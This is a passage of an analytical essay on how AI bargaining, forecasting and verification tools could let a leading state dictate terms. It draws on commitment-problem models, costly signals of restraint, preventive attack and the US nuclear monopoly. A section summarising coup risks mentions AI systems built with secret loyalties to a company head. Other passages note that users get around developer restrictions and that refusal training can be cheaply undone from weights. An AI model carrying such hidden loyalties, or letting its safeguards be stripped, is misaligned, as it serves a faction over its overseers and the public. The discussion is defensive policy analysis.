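| Surrogate goal | Change what the target's delegate cares about, and prove to the adversary that it will concede as readily as before |

A follower with no tools can use hardly any of these. Getting tools after the leader has committed may also be too late, because a leader whose program already demands 70 has no reason to read the follower's program. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals in particular may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), AI agents wrote and carried out their own contracts in a bargaining task, and they performed poorly in asymmetric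 settings, where the parties were unequal.

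## Would a leader use its head start to dictate terms?

The argument that a leader would use better tools to dictate terms, and so bring about a hegemonic outcome, has four premises:

1. The tools give the leader more power over others.
2. The leader can act without their consent.
3. The leader prefers dictated terms to agreed ones.
4. Nothing at home or abroad stops it.

People who argue that a leader would dictate terms usually have in mind something stronger than AI negotiators and forecasters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which one state is the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It then uses threats or force to stop every other AI programme, giving it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against all others indefinitely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a more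 protective version, in which a coalition of democracies builds superintelligence first and uses the advantage to defend liberal democracy.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes such plans but warns that some key decision makers take them seriously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Donald Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The quote shows that he wants to be first, but not what he would do afterwards.

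### Power without superior force

To dictate terms, the leader has to make refusal worse for the follower. Knowing the least the follower would accept isn't enough to reopen a settled division. Bargaining, forecasting and verification tools can't destroy anything themselves, but they can help the leader make refusal worse even if its weapons are no better than before.

Suppose several countries agree to stop trading with a follower. The follower would lose 30 under a complete embargo, but some of the countries secretly keep trading, so it loses only 10. If the leader's AI auditor catches most of the cheating, the loss rises to 25, and the follower will concede up to 25 to end the embargo. The leader has gained coercive power without new weapons, although it still needs the other countries to join in.

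A delegate that can't back down helps a leader make threats only if carrying them out would hurt the follower. Commitment tools therefore add most to the power of a leader that is already strong. A leader in coordination tools may also have a lead in weapons, because the same general-purpose models can forecast, negotiate and search for weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

The follower also has to notice the leader's power. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. A fight could start if the leader overrates its tools and asks for too much, or if the follower can't see how good they are and refuses a demand it should have accepted.

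### Going ahead without the follower

A leader may be able to dictate terms without threatening anyone. Suppose it invites other countries into a trading network where goods cross borders without inspection because its AI auditor has already checked the companies' records. The leader would profit even if the follower stayed out, but the follower's exporters would lose customers to companies in the network.

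| Situation | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the network | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Leader builds it without the follower | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Follower joins | 65 | 30 | 95 |

The follower joins freely, because 30 is better than 20, but it is 20 worse off than before. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, calls this "go-it-alone power". The leader doesn't have to bluff or commit itself to anything, because it would build the network even if the follower refused. If building it alone gave the leader only 45, the follower could refuse to join, and both would stay at 50.

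The network also reduces the total from 100 to 95, so the follower could offer to pay the leader not to build it. A payment of 16 would give the leader 66 and the follower 34, which is better for both than having the follower join. But the leader could take the money and build the network later. If a reliable AI auditor solved that problem, bargaining could avoid the loss of 5, but the follower would still have to pay at least 15 and would be worse off than before.

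Gruber applied the idea to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and European monetary union. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argues that nobody bullied Mexico and Canada into NAFTA, even though their governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it. In a later chapter on power politics and institutions, he writes that the architects of Europe's monetary regime could remove the old status quo as an option.

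But it is hard to know what a government privately dislikes. Mexico's president proposed a trade agreement to the United States in 1990, when Canada already had one. He may have feared being left out, as Gruber's account suggests, or simply have wanted free trade. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join such institutions, but disagrees with his explanation of why the institutions have grown in number and strength.

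Power can also decide which of several deals that benefit both sides the parties choose. Suppose the leader and the follower each start at 50 and can adopt one of two technical standards. The first gives the leader 75 and the follower 55, and the second reverses those numbers. Both deals lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other available deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that disputes over global communications were mostly about which point on this frontier to choose, and that the relative power of states helped to settle them. A leader that imposes the first standard has dictated the terms, but the outcome is still cooperative because the follower gains 5.

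Krasner also found that states were more likely to create shared rules when they couldn't settle a matter alone. A government can broadcast into another country or photograph it from space without permission, and states never agreed on rules for either. But two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even powerful states needed to agree on who could use which frequencies, and the rules they made changed as power shifted between states.

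A leader can predict a follower's moves without its help, so forecasting is more like satellite photography. Verification usually requires the follower to open its records to an auditor, which makes it more like sharing out radio frequencies, which also takes cooperation. A leader in verification therefore has to offer something in return, unless it can build a network that the follower has little choice but to join.

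### Why a leader might prefer an agreement

Dictating terms takes a lot of effort and resources if others resist, and the leader may regret it once the others catch up. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) studies states that had just won major wars. These states had a sudden advantage that might not last, much like a technological head start. According to the book, such a state can dominate the others, leave them to their own affairs, or build institutions that limit its own power as well as theirs. Ikenberry argues that leading states have had reason to build institutions, because favourable rules can outlast the power that created them.

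Suppose a leader and a follower are planning for the next 20 years and have 100 to share each year. While its lead lasts, the leader can dictate terms that give it 70 a year and the follower 10, with 20 lost to resistance and enforcement. Once the lead ends, the follower and its allies take 60 a year and leave the leader 40. Or the two sides can agree at the start on a fixed split for all 20 years.

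| Length of the lead | Leader's yearly average if it dictates | Follower's yearly average | Fixed shares for the leader that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 to 52.5 |
| 10 years | 55 | 35 | 55 to 65 |
| 20 years | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |

An agreement can benefit both sides however long the lead lasts, because it avoids the losses that resistance would cause. But the longer the lead, the worse the follower's terms. If the two sides split a total of 100 equally before the tools arrived, a follower facing a five-year lead could keep roughly its 50. One facing a ten-year lead would get between 35 and 45, which is still better than dictated terms. Institutions can therefore make the leader's dominance milder without preventing it.

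The two sides must also roughly agree on how long the lead will last. If the leader thinks it will last 20 years, it will want at least 70. If the follower thinks it will last five, it will concede no more than 52.5, so they won't reach a deal. This is a serious problem with AI because some people expect a small lead to grow quickly as AI systems build better AI systems, while others expect rivals to copy each advance within months. A leader that expects its power to keep growing has little reason to prepare for decline. The same is true of a government that cares only about the next five years, since in the example it could dictate terms for all five.

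Ikenberry argues that larger gaps in power make these bargains easier, because a very strong state can more easily give up short-term gains and weaker states have more reason to want limits on what it does. He also thinks that democracies find it easier to bind themselves, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence them. Followers still need to believe that the leader will keep its word when it no longer has to, and they have good reason to doubt that.

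Ikenberry's historical cases give the theory some support. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, a proposal for a general security guarantee failed, mainly because undemocratic governments couldn't make binding commitments. In 1919 an agreement was within reach, but Ikenberry blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, American mistakes and conflicts among the allies. The clearest success among his cases is the order that the United States and other industrial democracies built after 1945. He acknowledges that the Cold War gave the order's members another reason to cooperate, so he relies heavily on the fact that it survived the Soviet collapse.

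Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* praises Ikenberry's work on restraint but doubts that institutions such as NATO bind powerful states. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council approval, and Ikenberry returned to his argument in light of that war in *Reflections on After victory* (2019). He had already noted in *After Victory* that the United States tried to lock other states into the new institutions while leaving itself as free as possible.

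A leader might also help others because it benefits from a stable world. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needs one country to take responsibility for its stability. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory. In its benevolent version, the leader pays for public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they contribute. Suppose a worldwide system that warns of disease outbreaks costs 30 and is worth 40 to the leader and 10 to each of five followers. The leader will pay the full cost because it still gains 10, and each follower gains 10 for free. In the coercive version, the leader makes the followers pay.

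Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, shows that both versions of the theory depend on assuming that the benefits are public goods and that the other states can't organise to provide them together. If they can, a leader's decline may lead to a better overall outcome, with the benefits shared more fairly.

Neither assumption fits AI coordination tools very well. A forecasting system that requires a login isn't a public good, even if its published forecasts are, because its owner can charge for access or cut off a country that displeases it. Tools that help followers reach agreements and check compliance should also make it easier for them to pay for the disease-warning system themselves. Coordination tools could therefore make a benevolent leader less necessary, if the leader shares them.

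A leader may also hold back out of self-interest. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States might prefer using AI to grow faster than its adversaries over ruling as a tyrant. They doubt that the harm to its reputation from tyranny would be enough to convince those adversaries that it would hold back. Still, a leader that could become much richer without taking anything from others would have less reason to dictate terms than one competing for a fixed amount of wealth.

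### What nuclear weapons still protect

A follower with nuclear weapons can deter an attack on its survival, even if it loses every other contest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes two kinds of AI-enabled supremacy. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leader might have cyberweapons that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, or far better drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under a "strategic monopoly", the rival would lose that ability, and its fate would depend on the leader.

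*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let V be the prize for disarming the rival, π the probability of destroying its arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of striking. A strike pays only if:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If an attacker would gain 100 from a successful strike, lose 1,000 to retaliation after a failed one, and lose 10 by striking in either case, it needs a success rate above about 92% for the strike to be worthwhile. If it would lose 10,000 to retaliation, it needs more than 99%. These rates are very hard to reach because the attacker has to find nearly everything at once. A leader with an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines would find all ten only 60% of the time. It would need about a 99.2% chance for each submarine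 to reach 92% overall.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses this formula mainly as a contrast. Its model of the race to human-level AI assumes that the winner gains a strategic monopoly, dominating completely while the loser can't strike back, but it doesn't show how the winner would achieve this. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any state could, because many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, while others worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

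Forecasting tools could weaken deterrence if they become good at tracking weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence may make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons might quickly disable the systems used to command those forces. A mistaken forecast could also be dangerous. In the example with a 92% threshold, a leader that raised its estimate of success from 85% to 95% would judge a strike worthwhile, even if the true chance hadn't changed.

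A follower that expects to lose its deterrent may attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless AI research, but they think the risk would be higher if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to use their weapons in a crisis.

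Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against smaller demands. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation if an enemy is about to destroy it, but not if a rival demands lower tariffs or imposes a technical standard. So even if deterrence holds, a leader could dictate many of the terms that matter in ordinary diplomacy. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally lack this protection even against larger threats.

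### Who is the leader?

The leader could be a state, a company or a few people inside either, although the examples treat it as one party with one set of aims. A company can refuse service, raise prices or favour some customers, but it has no army. Its government may get the same tools by buying them or by taking control of the company. Patell and Guest add that foreign governments may assume a company and its government have close ties even where none exist. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached a superhuman level at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A follower may therefore react to a company's lead as if a rival government held it.

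Exclusive access inside a country could be more dangerous than a lead over other countries. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, whose refusal to cooperate limits what any ruler can do. Advanced AI could weaken this limit in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government or army later adopts.
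- A few people could keep the best tools for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design to themselves.

Forethought expects access to advanced AI to narrow both between projects and within them. Rising costs could leave only a few developers able to compete, and a government might merge them into one. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up its own development, a few months could mean a much larger gap in ability. Inside a company, executives could demand unrestricted access, citing security or productivity. As AI replaced researchers, fewer employees would be able to notice or object.

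Some of these risks require far more capable AI than exists today, such as robots that can replace soldiers. Coordination tools could help a faction sooner, because a coup depends heavily on what people expect others to do. Officers have good reason to oppose a coup they expect to fail, but they may stand aside if they expect it to succeed. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A tool that predicted which commanders would resist, and helped persuade the rest to stay in barracks, could give a small group control without superior force. The same tool would be less decisive between states, because a foreign army doesn't usually stand aside when it expects to lose.

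Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems, so they can keep one another in check. It also proposes that AI developers test their systems for secret loyalties, that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A powerful president or chief executive might remove some of these safeguards, but Forethought expects that to be harder if the safeguards are in place before anyone has a clear opportunity to seize power.

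A struggle over control could also weaken the leading country abroad. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* questions whether a state that won an AI race could keep its own politics stable. If a faction took over, it could inherit the country's technological lead without the courts, elections and open debate that limited earlier governments. In Ikenberry's account, those limits are much of what makes a democracy's commitments believable, so foreign governments would have less reason to trust the country's promises.

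## Can a leader with a temporary lead make promises that others believe?

A leader can want a fair settlement and still fail to get one, because a follower that expects to be much weaker next year has reason to doubt that the leader will keep its promises once it no longer needs to. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when it leads to a fight that both sides would rather avoid.

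Suppose the two sides divide a pie of size 1 in every period, and each values a slice next period at 0.9 of the same slice now. The whole stream of pies is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The leader is about to get tools that will leave the follower with no leverage at all. Until then the follower can still act, by attacking, sabotaging the leader's project or breaking off relations. Acting now would win it 0.4 of the stream on average, at a cost of 1:

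- Follower: 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3
- Leader, if the fight also costs it 1: 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

The fight wastes 2, so both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave the follower 0.35 of every pie, worth 3.5 to the follower and 6.5 to the leader. But the leader can't make the split permanent. From tomorrow it could take everything, so its promise of 0.35 in later periods is worth nothing. The most it can credibly offer is the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. The follower expects 3 from fighting, so it fights, even though neither side is misinformed.

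In Powell's model, the most that the rising side can credibly offer is:

1 + δ(B − M)

Here δ is the discount factor, B is the value of the whole stream, and M is what the rising side could get by force in the next period. In the example, M is 10, so the offer is 1. Suppose the tools only raised the leader's share in a fight from 0.6 to 0.8, and fighting still cost it 1. Then M would be 7, and the leader could credibly leave the follower up to 3 from the next period on, because it couldn't do better by fighting. Together with today's pie, that would be worth up to 3.7 to the follower now, so a deal is possible. But the follower could get only 1 by fighting in the next period, and a leader that bargained hard might push it down to that. A follower that expected this would value waiting at 1.9 and would still act now.

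Whether the declining side attacks depends on how large the shift in power is relative to how much a war would destroy. If both sides are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of everything, the declining side attacks once it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough. Very destructive weapons therefore weaken the motive for open war, but they do less to discourage sabotage that destroys little.

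Better forecasts don't solve this problem, and they can start the fight sooner. In Powell's example, Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, then went to war after becoming more certain that he wanted more than it was willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." A follower with an excellent forecasting tool might similarly discover that the leader intends to exploit it.

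### If the lead is temporary

A follower that expects to catch up has a reason to wait. Suppose it will regain its 0.4 share after k periods. If it waits, it gets today's pie, nothing while the lead lasts, and 0.4 of every pie after that, for a total value of 1 + 4 × 0.9^k. Acting is still worth 3, so the follower will wait only if the lead lasts six periods or fewer.

The length of lead the follower will tolerate depends heavily on the cost of acting. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.5, the follower will tolerate a lead of only four periods, and if it rises to 2, the follower will tolerate 13. At a cost of 3 or more, the follower never acts.

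A more patient follower tolerates a shorter lead, because it places more value on the future it stands to lose. With a discount factor of 0.95, it tolerates a lead of only five periods. With a factor of 0.8, it takes today's pie and waits however long the lead lasts. So a government that plans for decades may be more dangerous to a leader than one that thinks only about the next election.

A leader that knows its lead will end has reason to secure its gains before then. It could sabotage the follower's AI programme, cut off its supply of chips, or make it sign away the right to build its own tools. For similar reasons, some Americans wanted to use force against the Soviet Union before it got the atomic bomb.

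Powell's formula shows why a promise from the follower may not prevent this. In the last period of its lead, the leader could strike and seize the whole stream, worth 9 after a loss of 1. In the next period the follower will again be able to get 3 by fighting, so the most it can credibly offer the leader is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 7.3, which is less than the leader would get by striking.

A follower that foresees this can't count on ever regaining its share. The last column of the table shows how likely a permanent lock-in must be before the follower would rather act now.

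| Length of the lead | Value of waiting with no risk of lock-in | Highest risk of lock-in the follower will tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 4.60 | 44% |
| 3 periods | 3.92 | 31% |
| 5 periods | 3.36 | 15% |
| 6 periods | 3.13 | 6% |
| 7 periods | 2.91 | It acts even at no risk |

A short lead is reassuring only if the leader can convince the follower that it won't use the time to make its advantage permanent.

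### How a leader could signal restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This promise is narrow, because a leader could keep it and still dictate the terms of most treaties.

Their game has a leader that is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a costly signal, and the follower decides whether to attack. If there is no attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. To put some illustrative numbers on this, suppose that:

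- a preventive attack costs each side 10
- being trampled costs the follower 100
- trampling is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one
- if nobody attacks or tramples, both sides get 0

The follower attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10%, because 10% of 100 equals the cost of attacking. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Can it prevent an attack? |
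|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Not by itself |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Not by itself |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it tramples | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the money back if it doesn't trample | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk costs can't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from looking harmless. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive one would pay up to 60 because it would also get the chance to gain 50. The aggressive leader will therefore match any payment a restrained leader is willing to make. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fail for the same reason, since the leader pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

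By contrast, a penalty of 50 removes any reason for either kind of leader to trample. Both kinds accept it, so the follower never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know. Patell and Guest find one case in which tying hands does reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader may be so afraid of losing its advantage that it would rather fight at once than leave the advantage unused. If that fear counts for at least 10 and the penalty is at least 60, the aggressive leader won't pretend to be the other kind.

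It's hard to find a penalty large enough to make the leader keep its promise, because a cost that would deter it today may mean little once it is dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad behaviour in later dealings, but a dominant state may not care how they treat it. If AI makes the economy much larger, a financial penalty that seems enormous now could also become trivial.

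The other difficulty Patell and Guest raise is the type-shift problem, in which a restrained leader becomes aggressive. A new president may want different things, or the same one may change as total dominance comes within reach. With the numbers above, the follower attacks if it puts the chance of such a change above 10%, even if it is certain the leader means well today. Patell and Guest think this can undermine tied hands too, but that seems too pessimistic when the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 50 stops an aggressive leader, whether it was always aggressive or became so later, unless it values domination at more than 50.

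They also suggest measures the United States could start soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Regular diplomacy would help a little with the type-shift problem, because each meeting gives the other side new evidence about what the leader wants.

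These measures have gaps. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack could fall outside that definition because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Special oversight of AI-designed weapons could also alarm adversaries, who might take it as a sign that such weapons are coming. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

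### Deposits and locks

A leader could deposit something valuable with a third party that it would lose if it broke its promise, but the deposit would have to be very large. In the pie example, the leader would gain 3.5 pies by breaking a promise to give the follower 0.35 of every future pie, so it would have to deposit that much when it has only one pie.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as a deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This avoids having to decide when to return the deposit. A leader that got its deposit back on a fixed date could wait and attack the next day, although the delay might give the follower time to catch up. A leader with overwhelming force could try to take the chips back, but it would have to do so at the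 same moment as it attacked the follower, before the host country could destroy them.

A more drastic approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling impossible or very difficult. For example, the leader might build only AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do so whoever asks. Current methods can't ensure this, since users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. The guarantee would also have to cover any successor the AI helped build, and ordinary research that others could turn into weapons. A method for locking in an AI system's aims across generations would itself be dangerous, because someone could use it to lock in the wrong ones.

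The leader could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, an idea that goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler in the 1980s. Or it could set up a mechanism that automatically disables its own military data centres if it strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

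Both designs need a reliable way to tell who started a fight. The operator would have reason to fake an attack on itself, and its enemy to hide a real one. During negotiations, each side would argue for triggers that it secretly knew how to fool. A rule that a missile must not work inside a certain country's borders would be easier to agree on, because the missile only has to detect its own location.

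Patell and Guest acknowledge that these ideas are far from anything the American government would accept today. A leader that became good at making binding promises might also face demands for more and more of them, including unreasonable ones.

### Doubt makes reassurance easier

The follower in these examples is sure that the leader will become dominant. A real follower would have doubts, and Patell and Guest think this makes restraint much more practical. Suppose the follower sees a 50% chance that such dominance is possible at all, a 50% chance that this leader would then achieve it, and a 50% chance that a dominant leader would trample others. The overall risk is 12.5%, just above the 10% at which the follower attacks. If the leader lowers the last chance from 50% to 35%, the overall risk falls below 9% and the follower waits. If the follower were certain of the first two, the leader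 would have to lower the last one to 10%.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays published by RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, because they are then more likely to miscalculate. This is compatible with the view that doubt can make a typical government less afraid, because doubt can also lead some governments to overestimate the threat badly, and one badly frightened government can start a war.

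### Who checks the leader?

If only the leader has good verification tools, it can check others but can't prove much about itself. Suppose both sides agree to freeze their weapons programmes, and only the leader has an AI auditor that can go through a government's records. The leader can confirm that the follower has stopped, but the follower has to take the leader's word. The leader could lend out its auditor, but the follower couldn't tell from the auditor's report whether it had been rigged.

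This hurts the leader as well. In the pie example, the leader can't make a believable promise, and the resulting fight leaves it with 5. A binding deal could have given it as much as 7, so it should be willing to sacrifice up to 2 to make its promises checkable.

Even an honest auditor would have a difficult job. Patell and Guest point out that the follower has to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no dangerous ones it doesn't know about. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country. A system that passes inspection also may not stay harmless, because anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests.

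The two sides could build the verifier together, or publish its design so that anyone can examine it. The follower could also ask for 20 copies of the device, take 19 apart and use the last. If the leader had rigged one copy, the follower would have only a 1 in 20 chance of using it, and otherwise could find the tampering.

This wouldn't reveal a flaw in the design, because all 20 copies would share it. With better AI, the leader is more likely to be able to hide such a flaw, or to find an accidental one and keep quiet about it. Publishing the design also shows cheats what the verifier checks. And if the verifier is itself a large AI model, inspecting it won't reliably show what it will do. A seal or an electricity meter on a data centre is easier to trust but reveals much less.

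Joint building may also require the leader to teach the follower how its tools work, which would shorten the lead. A leader that mainly fears a preventive attack may find this worthwhile, but one that wants to keep its bargaining advantage has less reason to agree.

The verifier also has to warn the follower of a broken promise before the balance of power shifts, because the follower can do little afterwards. Verification is therefore much more useful for a promise not to build something, which the follower can check while it still has leverage, than for a promise to behave well after the shift.

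*The Manhattan Trap* argues that promises not to build superintelligence could plausibly be checked, because such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the wider economy. It notes that verification has worked under these conditions in the past. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost the same and both sectors depend heavily on the technology. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would then expose commercial and military secrets. Their description fits bargaining and forecasting tools better, since the same model can draft a supply contract and help plan an ultimatum.

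Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. This could make rivals within the cartel less suspicious of one another. Followers outside it would still depend on what its members chose to tell them.

A follower that opens its records can also weaken its position in later disputes. Powell discusses a related model by Fearon, in which states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. The states never fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a large enough sudden shift, which giving up a mountain pass could cause, leads to war. So a follower may be more willing to open its records a few at a time than all at once.

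### How likely is a preventive attack?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage a state that made a bid for AI dominance. It calls this "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutually assured destruction (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). The threat of sabotage is supposed to keep the peace by discouraging such bids.

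*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, expecting only a limited war to follow. By its argument, a state could race safely only if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because of commitment problems.

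RAND's researchers are much less worried. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. That fits the pie example, in which a leader near the end of its lead has a strong reason to strike. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the odds are highest if leaders expect the first mover to gain a decisive advantage quickly and keep it. Both sides of this debate rely on theory and scenarios, since there has never been a race quite like this one.

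The main reason to doubt that a follower would attack is that its nuclear deterrent would probably survive. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that an attacker could never properly test a disarming strike. Even if missile defence became excellent, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance.

The follower would then keep some leverage after the shift. In the pie example, it has no reason to act if it can keep about 0.23 of every later pie, because 1 + 9 × 0.23 = 3.07. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

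A follower may also have better options than attacking. Karl Mueller, in another chapter, suggests that China might let American companies make the discoveries, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to be able to follow technical progress inside American projects. It also notes that influential people in China seemed more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models would lead to superintelligence. If so, they would have seen less reason to attack, but such opinions can change quickly.

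Mueller stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. He advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential when a rival is nervous. This is difficult because AI companies attract investors by making large claims, and the government's statements get much less attention.

He expects a major war to remain the easiest kind of attack to deter, because everyone can see how destructive it would be. Sabotage and cyberattacks require less of the attacker, who may also hope to stay hidden. But an attack small enough to hide may do too little damage to stop a large AI industry spread over many sites.

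A war over an AI negotiator or auditor seems unlikely, but a breakdown in cooperation is more plausible. A follower that expects the leader to use today's agreement against it can refuse to sign, keep its records closed or stop sharing data, all at little risk. With coordination tools, the commitment problem may therefore mostly prevent agreements, and agreements that never happen are much harder to count than wars.

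Other RAND researchers would rather make attacks less tempting than rely on threats of sabotage. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster however the race goes, partly by making its AI industry harder to disrupt.

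Mueller points out that protection and reassurance can conflict. If a leader hardens its data centres, they become more difficult to attack, but the leader also gives up a way to reassure the follower, which could otherwise damage the data centres if the leader broke its word. Mueller therefore sees most promise in measures that protect the leader without threatening anyone, such as better methods of tracing who carried out a cyberattack.

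## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the most destructive weapon yet made, and it had shown that it was willing to use it. If countries with a temporary lead tend to dictate terms, the United States should have done so in this period.

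While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, its leaders hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating, but they gained almost nothing from the Soviets. They gained more from Britain, an ally. They never attacked the Soviet Union, although several generals and a famous philosopher urged them to.

### A small arsenal

The United States had far fewer bombs than most people assumed. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher ones.

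| Year | Official count | NRDC count, end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* also puts the total at 13, but at the end of June 1947. So the two columns probably differ mainly because the official count is from the middle of each year. By either count, the United States added most of the bombs just before its monopoly ended. The first mass-produced model went into production only in March 1949.

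Delivering the bombs was another problem. The first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). The United States adapted only 65 B-29s for the job (Air & Space Magazine, *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*). The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that only about 30 were in service in 1948, and that 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. The planes couldn't reach most Soviet targets from American soil and return, so they needed bases abroad.

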